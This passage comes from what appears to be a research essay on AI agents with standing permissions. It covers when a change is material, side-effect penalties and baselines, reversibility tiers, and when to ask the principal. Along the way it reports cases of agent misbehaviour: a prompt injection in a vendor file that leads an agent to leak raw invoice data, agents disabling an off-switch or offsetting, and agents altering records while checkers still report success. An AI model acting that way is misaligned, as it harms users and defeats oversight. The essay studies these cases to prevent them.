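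The importance of a fact also depends on what the principal already knew. In *TSC*, the document sent to shareholders did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court would not rule this omission material without a trial, because the document did disclose that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors. Marshall added that omitting the stake and the nominees would have been materially misleading as a matter of law. Similarly, if a manager has written "our heating bill doubles in winter," the doubling is immaterial when it happens.

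A change in circumstances can also be material to one permission and not to another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of an agent whose permission to trade on its own rests on tests in normal markets. A severe market disruption can undermine those tests even if the agent hasn't changed, and the agent might then be allowed only to recommend trades. An agent that was only allowed to recommend trades from the start might keep all its authority through the same disruption.

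So whether a difference is material depends on the particular permission. The best general definition adapts the one in *Montgomery*: a difference is material if a reasonable person in the principal's position, knowing and wanting what she did when she gave the permission, would want to decide again, or if the agent knows or should know that this particular principal would. Calculations of harm and lists of effects help to apply this definition but cannot replace it.

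No provider can publish a complete list of material changes that suits everyone. Even defaults for a whole area of life, such as travel, may be too coarse. In the data-sharing study, participants facing travel tasks chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving their calendar but only 17.8% of those involving their cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. But a new payee account will matter under almost any permission to make payments, so a provider can reasonably have its agent ask about that by default and let the principal relax the rule.

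### Small steps and the reference point

Suppose a supplier raises its $400 bill by 5% twenty times in a row. The final bill is 400 × 1.05²⁰, or about $1,061, which is 2.65 times the original. If the agent asks for approval only when a bill is more than 10% above the previous one, it never asks. If it applies the same 10% threshold to the original $400, it asks at the second increase, when the bill reaches $441.

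Changes should therefore be measured against what the principal had in mind when she gave the permission, and only she should be able to change that baseline. Neither the agent's past payments nor her silence should change it. EU procurement law similarly measures its cumulative limit on changes against the initial contract.

Even if the agent resets the reference point only to bills she has approved, it can move too easily. Ten approved increases of 10% multiply the bill by about 2.6. The agent should therefore show her the original bill as well as last month's, so that she can see the total change.

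If the reference point is fixed, inflation of 3% a year takes a bill that has not changed in real terms past the 10% limit in the fourth year. Asking the manager once every four years seems tolerable. If it isn't, she can link the reference figure to a price index that she chooses beforehand.

Small differences can also add up when they can't be measured. An agent might accept a new supplier because it resembles one on the manager's list, then another because it resembles the new one. After twenty such steps, an agent with permission to pay stationery suppliers could be paying a management consultant. The agent should compare each new supplier with the manager's original list.

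### Harmless actions that do harm together

Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to a restaurant while trying to book a table. If the booking fails, the restaurant still has the address. If the agent tries ten restaurants, all ten may have it, and the user might have agreed to any one of those disclosures but not to all of them.

Some combinations of actions are forbidden even though each action looks fine on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note in a vendor's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows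 where the report's contents came from can see the problem.

One study tested what reviewers need to see by giving 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a display that contained the same facts but stated the combined consequence, they approved 24.2%.

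The benefit of that last display is uncertain. Its estimated improvement over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. They also approved fewer legitimate requests with the combined display than with the ordinary prompt (85.8% versus 91.7%), and the median decision took about twice as long.

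Risks also accumulate when the actions have nothing to do with one another. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) estimates the risk from an agent with many learned skills as the chance that at least one of them causes a violation:

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the risk from skill i, and the formula assumes the risks are independent. The same formula works for payments. If each payment has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 21% over a year of 240 payments and 63% over a thousand.

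A high total risk doesn't by itself make the next payment material. A manager who expects hundreds of payments has accepted that a few may go wrong, but if she expected twenty, she has not accepted the risk of a thousand. The paper also offers a version of the formula that averages the risk over use. For identical payments, this average is always 0.1%, however many the agent makes. That is useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't show how the total risk grows with each payment.

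Adding up separate risks can also miss how actions affect one another. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that details a person shares for separate tasks can reveal more in combination, and that a request may become more persuasive once the person trusts the assistant. Their position paper identifies mechanisms to investigate but doesn't measure how often they cause harm.

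### Why a limit needs a list, and a list needs limits

A numerical threshold requires everything to be measured in the same unit. Money works for invoices, but it is hard to put a price on reading the payroll file or accepting a clause that gives up the firm's right to sue. Any figure would be a guess, and if the agent made that guess, it would in effect set its own limits. The manager can instead leave both actions off the list of what the agent may do.

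A list of permitted kinds of action can allow supplier payments and forbid changes to bank details, but it can't distinguish one $400 payment from a thousand, or $400 from $400,000. Adding a separate entry for "payments over $500" puts a threshold inside the list. In practice, each permitted kind of action needs its own limits, including one on the running total.

*Basic* argues against relying on rules like these. The company wanted merger talks to count as material only once the parties had agreed in principle on price and structure. The Court replied that a rule making any single fact always decisive "must necessarily be overinclusive or underinclusive", and that being easy to apply did not excuse this flaw.

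For agents, ease of application deserves more weight. The harness can enforce a $500 limit without understanding the invoice, while a model's judgement about consent can fail just when the manager needs it. But limits and lists should only determine when the agent must stop and ask, because staying within them does not show that a payment is authorised. Suppose the usual supplier sends its usual $400 bill with the usual bank details, but the agent has read an email reporting that the goods never arrived. The payment is within every limit and the supplier is on the list, yet the agent has good reason to know that the manager would want to decide again.

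## How can side effects be measured, and against what baseline?

The office manager can set a limit for every kind of effect she thinks of, but her agent may cause others. AI safety researchers have looked for a way to penalise unwanted effects without the designer having to list them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent told to carry a box across a room, which shouldn't break a vase on the way even though nobody mentioned vases.

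Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If the designer rewards only speed and the vase stands on the shortest path, the agent learns to walk through it. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β scales the penalty for that change. With a well-chosen β, an agent still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty, but it walks round the vase because breaking it would save only a few seconds, which are worth less than the penalty.

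### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes anything, but otherwise the agent is penalized for what other people do. Krakovna and colleagues simulate a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, that can't be undone, so an agent that is only passing by can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

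The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. A customer taking sushi from a conveyor belt would have eaten it anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. An agent penalized for deviations does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back so that it breaks. Researchers call this offsetting.

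To prevent this, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by smashing it later. Some effects are delayed, as when a vase dropped from a tower is still whole a moment later, so Turner and colleagues simulate some way ahead. They compare a future in which the agent acts now and then stops with one in which it does nothing.

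The stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage that its own earlier action will cause. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no reason to do so. They therefore recommend the inaction baseline, although the 2019 revision of their earlier paper had favoured the stepwise one.

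### Measuring the distance

One possible measure of distance from the baseline is how hard it would be to return to it. This measure ignores the size of the damage. Once an agent has broken an egg, it can't return to the baseline, so it already receives the maximum penalty, and setting fire to the kitchen would not increase it.

*Relative reachability* instead asks how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

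d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and S is the set of all possible states. R(s, x) is the reachability of state x from s. If nothing happens by chance, it equals γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to reach x and γ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. An unreachable state has reachability 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across S compared with the baseline, and gains don't count.

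*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where λ works like β and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more on almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

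The *future-tasks* approach of Krakovna and colleagues gives a bonus for leaving later tasks possible:

bonus = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s, s′)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. If nothing happens by chance, Vᵢ is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′, where n and n′ are the numbers of steps task i takes from the actual state and from the baseline. A task that would have become impossible in the baseline too adds nothing, so the agent has no reason to rescue the sushi.

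### Freeing disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and a 10 GB folder of old files is the obvious candidate. The agent can move it to another drive, compress it or delete it. Assume that the folder has four possible states, that moving and compressing take one step each and can be undone in one step, and that going from "moved" to "compressed" means moving the folder back first. With γ = 0.9, relative reachability gives these penalties:

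| Action | Reachability of "on the disk" | Reachability of "moved" | Reachability of "compressed" | Reachability of "deleted" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Move | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Compress | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Deleting the folder loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, or an average of 0.70 over the four states. If each future task is to put the folder into one of these states, and all the tasks are equally likely, the future-tasks bonus falls by the same amounts (before multiplying by β and D).

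The choice still depends on β. Suppose there is no second drive, compression frees 6 GB, and the task reward is the share of the 10 GB freed. Compressing gives a reward of 0.6 − 0.05β and deleting gives 1 − 0.70β, so the agent deletes the folder if β is below about 0.62 and compresses it otherwise.

AUP needs some goals to measure against, for example reading the old files and installing a large program. Moving the folder puts the files one step further away (from 1 to 0.9) and the installation one step closer (from 0.9 to 1), for a total penalty of 0.2 before scaling. Deleting the folder gives a penalty of 1.1. Half of the penalty for moving it comes from the free space that the user asked for.

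Suppose the company's cleanup program will delete the folder tonight anyway. The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to block that program. The inaction baseline penalizes the agent for deleting the folder this afternoon, but only until the program runs, because after that the folder would have been gone anyway. If the user was planning to retrieve a file from the folder before going home, the four states in the table don't include the loss of that file.

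### What the early experiments found

The researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms divided into squares. For the 2019 revision of their first paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried each baseline with each distance measure on the sushi, the vase and a box that the agent could get permanently stuck in a corner. Relative reachability and AUP both did well on all three with the stepwise baseline. But for each penalty and environment, the researchers picked the β that worked best by the designer's true preferences, which a real designer couldn't measure so easily.

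In 2019, Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline reached the best outcome in all five gridworlds they tested, including one where the agent could disable its off-switch. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed in that gridworld and in the one with a vase. Attainable utility preservation needed as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals, probably because breaking something makes many unrelated goals harder to achieve.

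In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents for about five million steps in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. They measured side effects by counting damage to green cells, which the task reward ignored. On the task with randomly appearing cells, a penalty based on a single auxiliary goal cut side effects to 39% of an unpenalised agent's and raised reward to 111%. On a task that involved removing red cells, it cut side effects by only a quarter. When the penalty was too heavy, the agent stopped moving.

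In the future-tasks experiments, also from 2020, an agent with an inaction baseline avoided every side effect in gridworlds small enough to compute the agent's bonus exactly. Without the baseline, the agent took the sushi. In a larger puzzle, where the bonus could only be estimated with a neural network, side effects fell from 3 per run to about 1.

### Language-model agents since 2025

An agent working in someone's mailbox has no list of possible states to count. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace AUP's goals with scores from other models. The agent picks the action with the highest

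U(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own rating of the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. After each step, λ rises if the agent has just done something on the designer's list of unwanted outcomes, and falls slightly if it hasn't. In this way the system searches for the right λ while it runs.

The test used text adventure games with ethical choices, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the unconstrained player had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but so did the reward, to 39.5. The penalty doesn't require a list of bad actions, but someone still has to recognise violations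 afterwards. The games also have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and real tasks rarely have actions labelled in this way.

Much of the other recent work measures side effects in tests instead of training agents to avoid them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as changes outside the user's authorisation during ordinary work, and found some in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Its baseline is what the user authorised, rather than what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so researchers must decide what the permission covers before they can measure the damage.

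Testers also have to look beyond the thing the agent was asked to change. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused 20 cases of damage on one task, and in 18 of them the task's checker recorded a success. The checker tested the status field of a record, while the agents had altered its description, its notes or another record. Comparing the whole database before and after the task caught all 20.

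*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) adds a recovery drill and counts as permanent only the losses that remain after it, ignoring the agent's own account of what happened. This is useful because deleting a folder does less harm when there is a working backup. But *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests recovery as a separate skill, using 50 scenarios in which an agent must repair harm already done. A drill on a prepared database may be easier than a real repair.

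### Objections and replies

A measure of side effects depends on which effects it counts. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. The system might choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. A penalty on all change would also discourage unexpected benefits, such as a free way of capturing carbon dioxide.

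The disk example has the same weakness. Suppose a colleague has a link to the old folder, and moving or compressing the folder permanently breaks the link. Both actions had a penalty of zero, ignoring how many steps each change takes. If the designer adds the link to the description of the world, there are five states instead of four, and each action now has a penalty of 0.2 because it makes one of the five unreachable.

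Random goals worked surprisingly well in SafeLife, so Turner et al. could argue that nobody needs a perfect list of goals. That argument is less convincing for an office, where a random goal about disk space is unlikely to involve a colleague's link.

Inaction is also a poor standard of safety for some jobs. Doing nothing while driving on a winding road would cause a crash and spill any coffee in the car, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize an agent that drives safely but spills the coffee. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative proposed in 2021, which compares the agent with one that hands every decision to a human. This suits office work better, but the firm has to guess what a busy person would have decided.

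Researchers still disagree about offsetting. Closing the front door after leaving is good offsetting, and smashing the rescued vase is bad. Krakovna and colleagues would allow both but reward the agent for as long as the task stays done, which gives it an incentive to keep the vase intact. Lindner and colleagues object that this also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear finished state. They suggest identifying which effects are consequences of the task and protecting only those. That seems feasible for "pay our routine supplier invoices", because the purpose of the payment is for the supplier to keep the money.

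In a sensitive enough environment, almost any action changes a great deal, so a designer who lowers the penalty weight λ step by step may find that the agent goes straight from doing nothing to doing harm. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures. They also suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask, which fits a standing permission well because the principal is usually available.

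### People who gave no permission

These measures mostly track what the agent could still do, which can be a poor measure of what other people lose. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else, though the agent's own options may hardly change. One remedy is to account for other people's interests directly. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) complements impact measures by having the agent project some of its own rewards onto others, but this works only where others value the same things.

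Counting every effect on outsiders would go too far. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's order changes a vendor's books and a rival's revenue, and may affect workers' safety if the product is safety-critical. The rival has no right to the sale, but the workers have a right not to be put in danger. As in Manson's account of consent, it matters which effects would wrong someone who hadn't permitted them, and a measure of distance can't be used to identify them.

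The principal's consent can't settle the matter either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected rarely got notice or a way to challenge the action. Agency law protects them partly by holding principals liable. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that nobody could trust agents if principals could keep the gains and disown the harms. But liability requires tracing the harm to a principal, and the company receiving those millions of queries couldn't identify the account behind them.

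### Tiers of reversibility

Permission systems tend to use much simpler measures than a penalty formula. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes. The examples below are illustrative.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act | List the old files |
| R1 | The agent can restore the previous state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Move a private folder to the user's other drive |
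| R2 | A further step makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Book a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Remove a colleague's access |
| R4 | Nothing can undo it | Never act alone | Send the folder to an outsider |

This classification is easy to apply, but a tool's class depends on more than its name. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy after another person had edited the file erased that person's work every time. Restoring a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text in simple text boxes in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Sufi also rated 148 tools with AI suggestions, and 75 of the ratings matched the draft classes. Most of the other ratings were higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might see the change.

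*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns tiers into a score between 0 and 1, and gives a sequence of steps the score of its least reversible step. The system blocked any change scoring below 0.80. On simulated customer-service tasks, this raised average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business. Blocking helped four weaker models with airline bookings, but the strongest models did worse on both airline and retail tasks. Task reward doesn't measure the harm the system prevented, so the result mainly shows that strict blocking can lower task performance.

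Other systems combine reversibility with different risks. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* combines the irreversibility of a robot's action, the time since consent, the number of handovers between robots and the vagueness of the instruction, with illustrative weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 in its hospital example. Giving a patient medicine scores 0.495, above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask for consent again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215. For clearly irreversible actions, the robot always asks, whatever the score.

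Reversibility is a poor measure of a side effect's size. Moving 50,000 files in the middle of the working day is reversible, but the staff may be unable to work until the evening. Reversibility is also no guide to whether the user wanted the change, since an agent could snoop through a private folder and undo the search by closing it. And putting all bank transfers in a single class misses the fact that a fraudster won't refund a mistaken payment, but a supplier the manager has used for years usually will.

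### Side effects in a test of material change

For judging a permission, inaction is the wrong baseline. Measured against doing nothing, the main effect of paying an invoice is that $400 leaves the account, which is what the manager asked for. A better baseline is the ordinary way of doing the task, as she would have expected it when she gave the permission. For each kind of effect k:

side effectₖ = effectₖ(what the agent plans) − effectₖ(the ordinary way)

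Because the firm loses the discount, paying a $400 invoice on arrival costs it $8 more than including that invoice in a single monthly payment. Five such invoices a month cost an extra $40, or $480 a year, so the agent has to add up the differences from the day it received the permission. As with the reference point for bills, only the principal should be able to change what counts as the ordinary way. Otherwise, the agent could make any side effect disappear by redescribing it as normal.

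The result is evidence of whether a change is material under the previous section's definition, which asks if a reasonable principal, or this particular one, would want to decide again. A large total suggests that the principal would, and so does an effect that the ordinary way of doing the task doesn't have at all, such as a broken link or a waived right to sue. Gains for the agent should count too, as they do in AUP. If the agent gives itself administrator access to download an invoice, the firm may lose nothing that day, but the manager would probably want to know.

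Effects on outsiders need a separate entry, because the manager's indifference doesn't make them acceptable. One test for unintended outcomes in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) is whether a careful, competent agent could have done the task without causing them. A user who asks an agent to delete temporary files hasn't asked it to delete unrelated files from the same directory. If those files belong to a colleague, the user may not have the power to permit their deletion.

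## When should an agent go ahead, and when should it ask?

An agent often can't tell whether a difference is material. If the usual supplier bills $900 instead of $400, the agent can pay, do nothing or ask the office manager. Asking takes her time, delays the payment and makes her a little less attentive to the next question. As a basic rule, the agent should ask when it expects her answer to improve the outcome enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

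### What an answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave this rule a mathematical form. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out an action that is worth U to her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off. An agent that asks for approval is in the same position. Its gain from waiting is

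gain = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the expected value, and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the best the robot can do alone. If she allows an action exactly when it is good for her, the formula becomes

gain = min( E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) )

The good that a robot would lose by never acting can't be negative, and neither can the harm it would do by always acting. So asking a person who always answers correctly never hurts if the question takes no time or other resources.

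Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the principal always answers correctly, she allows the action only when it would turn out well, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. Her answer adds 9 − 4 = 5, and the agent should ask if the downside of asking is less than that.

Now suppose she is tired and approves 90% of bad actions. Asking is then worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5, only 0.5 more than going ahead without asking. If she refused bad actions at the rates in Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, about 17% early in a session and 5% late, the gain would be 0.85 early and 0.25 late. The table shows how the results change with the chance that the action is bad.

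| Chance that the action is bad | Value of going ahead | Gain from asking an attentive principal | Gain from asking a tired principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | −8 | 7 | −6.5 |
| 50% | −20 | 5 | −17.5 |

In the last two rows, the agent would do nothing if it couldn't ask. Asking the tired principal is much worse than doing nothing, because she approves most of the bad actions. So an agent with serious doubts about a payment should not treat a quick yes as settling them, but should explain what worries it or hold the payment.

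These figures hold only if the agent's probabilities are accurate and the principal approves every good action. If the tired principal also refuses one good action in ten, asking is worth 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6, which is less than going ahead. An overconfident agent can also make the wrong choice. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 10%, it expects to gain 0.5 from an answer that is worth 5. Asking subtracts 1 from the payoff, so the agent doesn't ask.

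Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one gets little done. Making the robot more uncertain reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for agents that can do almost anything on a computer.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

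gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′(U) measures how much likelier she is to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, as a power cut might. Waiting pays only if her answers track the value of the action closely enough to make up for that loss. The paper's example of someone who can't answer usefully is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

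The rule also gives a basis for setting the threshold for expected loss. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the manager's time, which costs the firm $1. On the earlier illustrative figures, an ordinary $400 invoice isn't worth a question, but the $4,000 bill and the new bank details are, because their expected losses are above $1. If the manager knows no more about the supplier's bank than the agent does, calling the supplier is more useful than asking her.

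The calculation is useful when an agent is unsure whether a permission covers an action. It can't authorise an action the agent knows is outside the permission, such as a $4 donation to charity, however sure the agent is that the manager would agree.

### Why instructions always leave gaps

The office manager could save herself some questions by writing a longer instruction, but no instruction could cover every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for AI systems with what economists call incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out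 what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Parties to a contract leave some gaps deliberately. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may leave a point for a court to settle. A standing permission that tells the agent to ask about unusual cases works like planned renegotiation, because the manager doesn't have to decide in advance how to treat a supplier she has never heard of.

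An agent can fill most gaps in its instructions without asking. If someone pays a mover by the box and a vase is in the way, the mover walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The mover doesn't need to ask whether to break it, because the answer is obvious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that contracts between people also contain implied terms, which come from law and custom. The mover knows that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a sacking or at least embarrassment. In agency law, a reasonable reading of the instruction fills gaps in much the same way.

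The answer is less obvious if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients need urgently and the only quick route goes through the vase. It changes again if the vase is sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. A mover who doesn't know these facts can't work out the answer from general norms, but asking one question might settle it. The paper therefore rejects both a fixed rule of minimum impact and attempts to build one community's values into the machine. It proposes research on systems that can consult outside norms as a person does, but it doesn't test such a system.

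Contracts also need a rule for who decides when the text gives no answer. Economists call the right to decide in such cases a control right. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, applies this idea to payment agents by recommending that a permission state how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user didn't specify. It also recommends that the agent pause for confirmation of unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods. The office manager could adopt that list after setting a number for "atypical."

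### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company rewrote on 29 October 2026, now includes a case very close to the office manager's. In the example, as described in a French press report, Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user lets ChatGPT pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. ChatGPT must still stop if the bank details change from one month to the next.

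In another example, a user wants ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline waives the fee only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. "By any means" is an extremely broad permission, but a reasonable person wouldn't take it to include fraud.

OpenAI also warns its models against deciding on the user's behalf. The new Model Spec text, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, allows a model to point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Dougherty's account of consent makes the same distinction between evidence of someone's wishes and permission.

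Standing prohibitions get similar treatment. If a user has told ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and then requests a chocolate cake, it asks once and places the order if she confirms. If she requests cupcakes for her child's class, it doesn't ask, because her rule was only about impulse orders. thezvi thinks users should be able to set rules that take real effort to override. The planned EU payment rules would make spending limits harder to override by delaying increases.

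The new version also lets users explicitly override the guidance on side effects, which no user could do before. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also made the guidance on authorisation and trade-offs clearer. Under the October 2025 version, models had to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. If the user's goals were unclear, the model had to minimise the irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

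OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's side-effects guidance as a rubric for grey areas that no single mechanical rule could replace. The model has to weigh reversibility, proportionality and the chance of a bad surprise against finishing the task quickly. The value-of-asking formula covers the same factors but requires numbers that an agent seldom has.

thezvi objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The example of the bank details seems open to this criticism, since almost any account of permission would have the agent stop. It would be harder to say what the agent should do if the same supplier's bill crept up to $4,900 without explanation.

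The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the model should act and why, relying more on character and judgement than on rules. It says that waiting for a person can cause long delays on long tasks, and encourages Claude to keep working in the meantime and to make its choices clear and reversible. But it also says that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. The formula supports this, because the possible loss is largest at that point and an answer can still prevent it.

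The constitution also says that if an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Authority can't expand as it passes down a chain of agents. So if the agent that reads the firm's mail reports that the manager has accepted a supplier's new account, the payment agent should look for the manager's original message before it pays.

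OpenAI reached a similar position. Under the 2025 version of its rules, text returned by tools has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some, and any sub-agent must work within the scope of the agent that delegated to it. The 2026 version also bars a model from getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

### Between acting and asking

If an agent can undo an action, it can often get most of the value of an answer without waiting for one, by acting first and reporting afterwards. Suppose a mistake reduces the value by 2 if it is undone and by 50 if it isn't, and asking a question reduces it by 1. In the earlier example, acting and reporting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, while asking an attentive principal is worth 9 − 1 = 8. But if the principal overlooks half of the reports, and the mistakes in those reports aren't undone, acting and reporting is worth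 only 6.4. Reporting afterwards therefore works better for a few actions that stand out than for hundreds that don't.

The agent can also prepare a reversible version of the action and leave the last step to the principal. In OpenAI's 2025 example, when a user asks for a mailbox cleanup, the model offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. The office manager's agent could likewise enter the $4,000 payment at the bank and leave her to release it. Judging a real payment, with the payee and amount in front of her, would be easier than answering an abstract question.

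A step that seems cautious can have side effects. In one of OpenAI's new examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model finds an old order in her email that mentions a severe peanut allergy. If the model adds a note about the allergy without telling her, it gives a restaurant medical information she never asked it to share. OpenAI wants the model to ask her before it orders. thezvi finds the dish a strange choice, because pad thai normally contains peanuts, but agrees with the broader point. A short question is a minor inconvenience compared with a severe allergic reaction.

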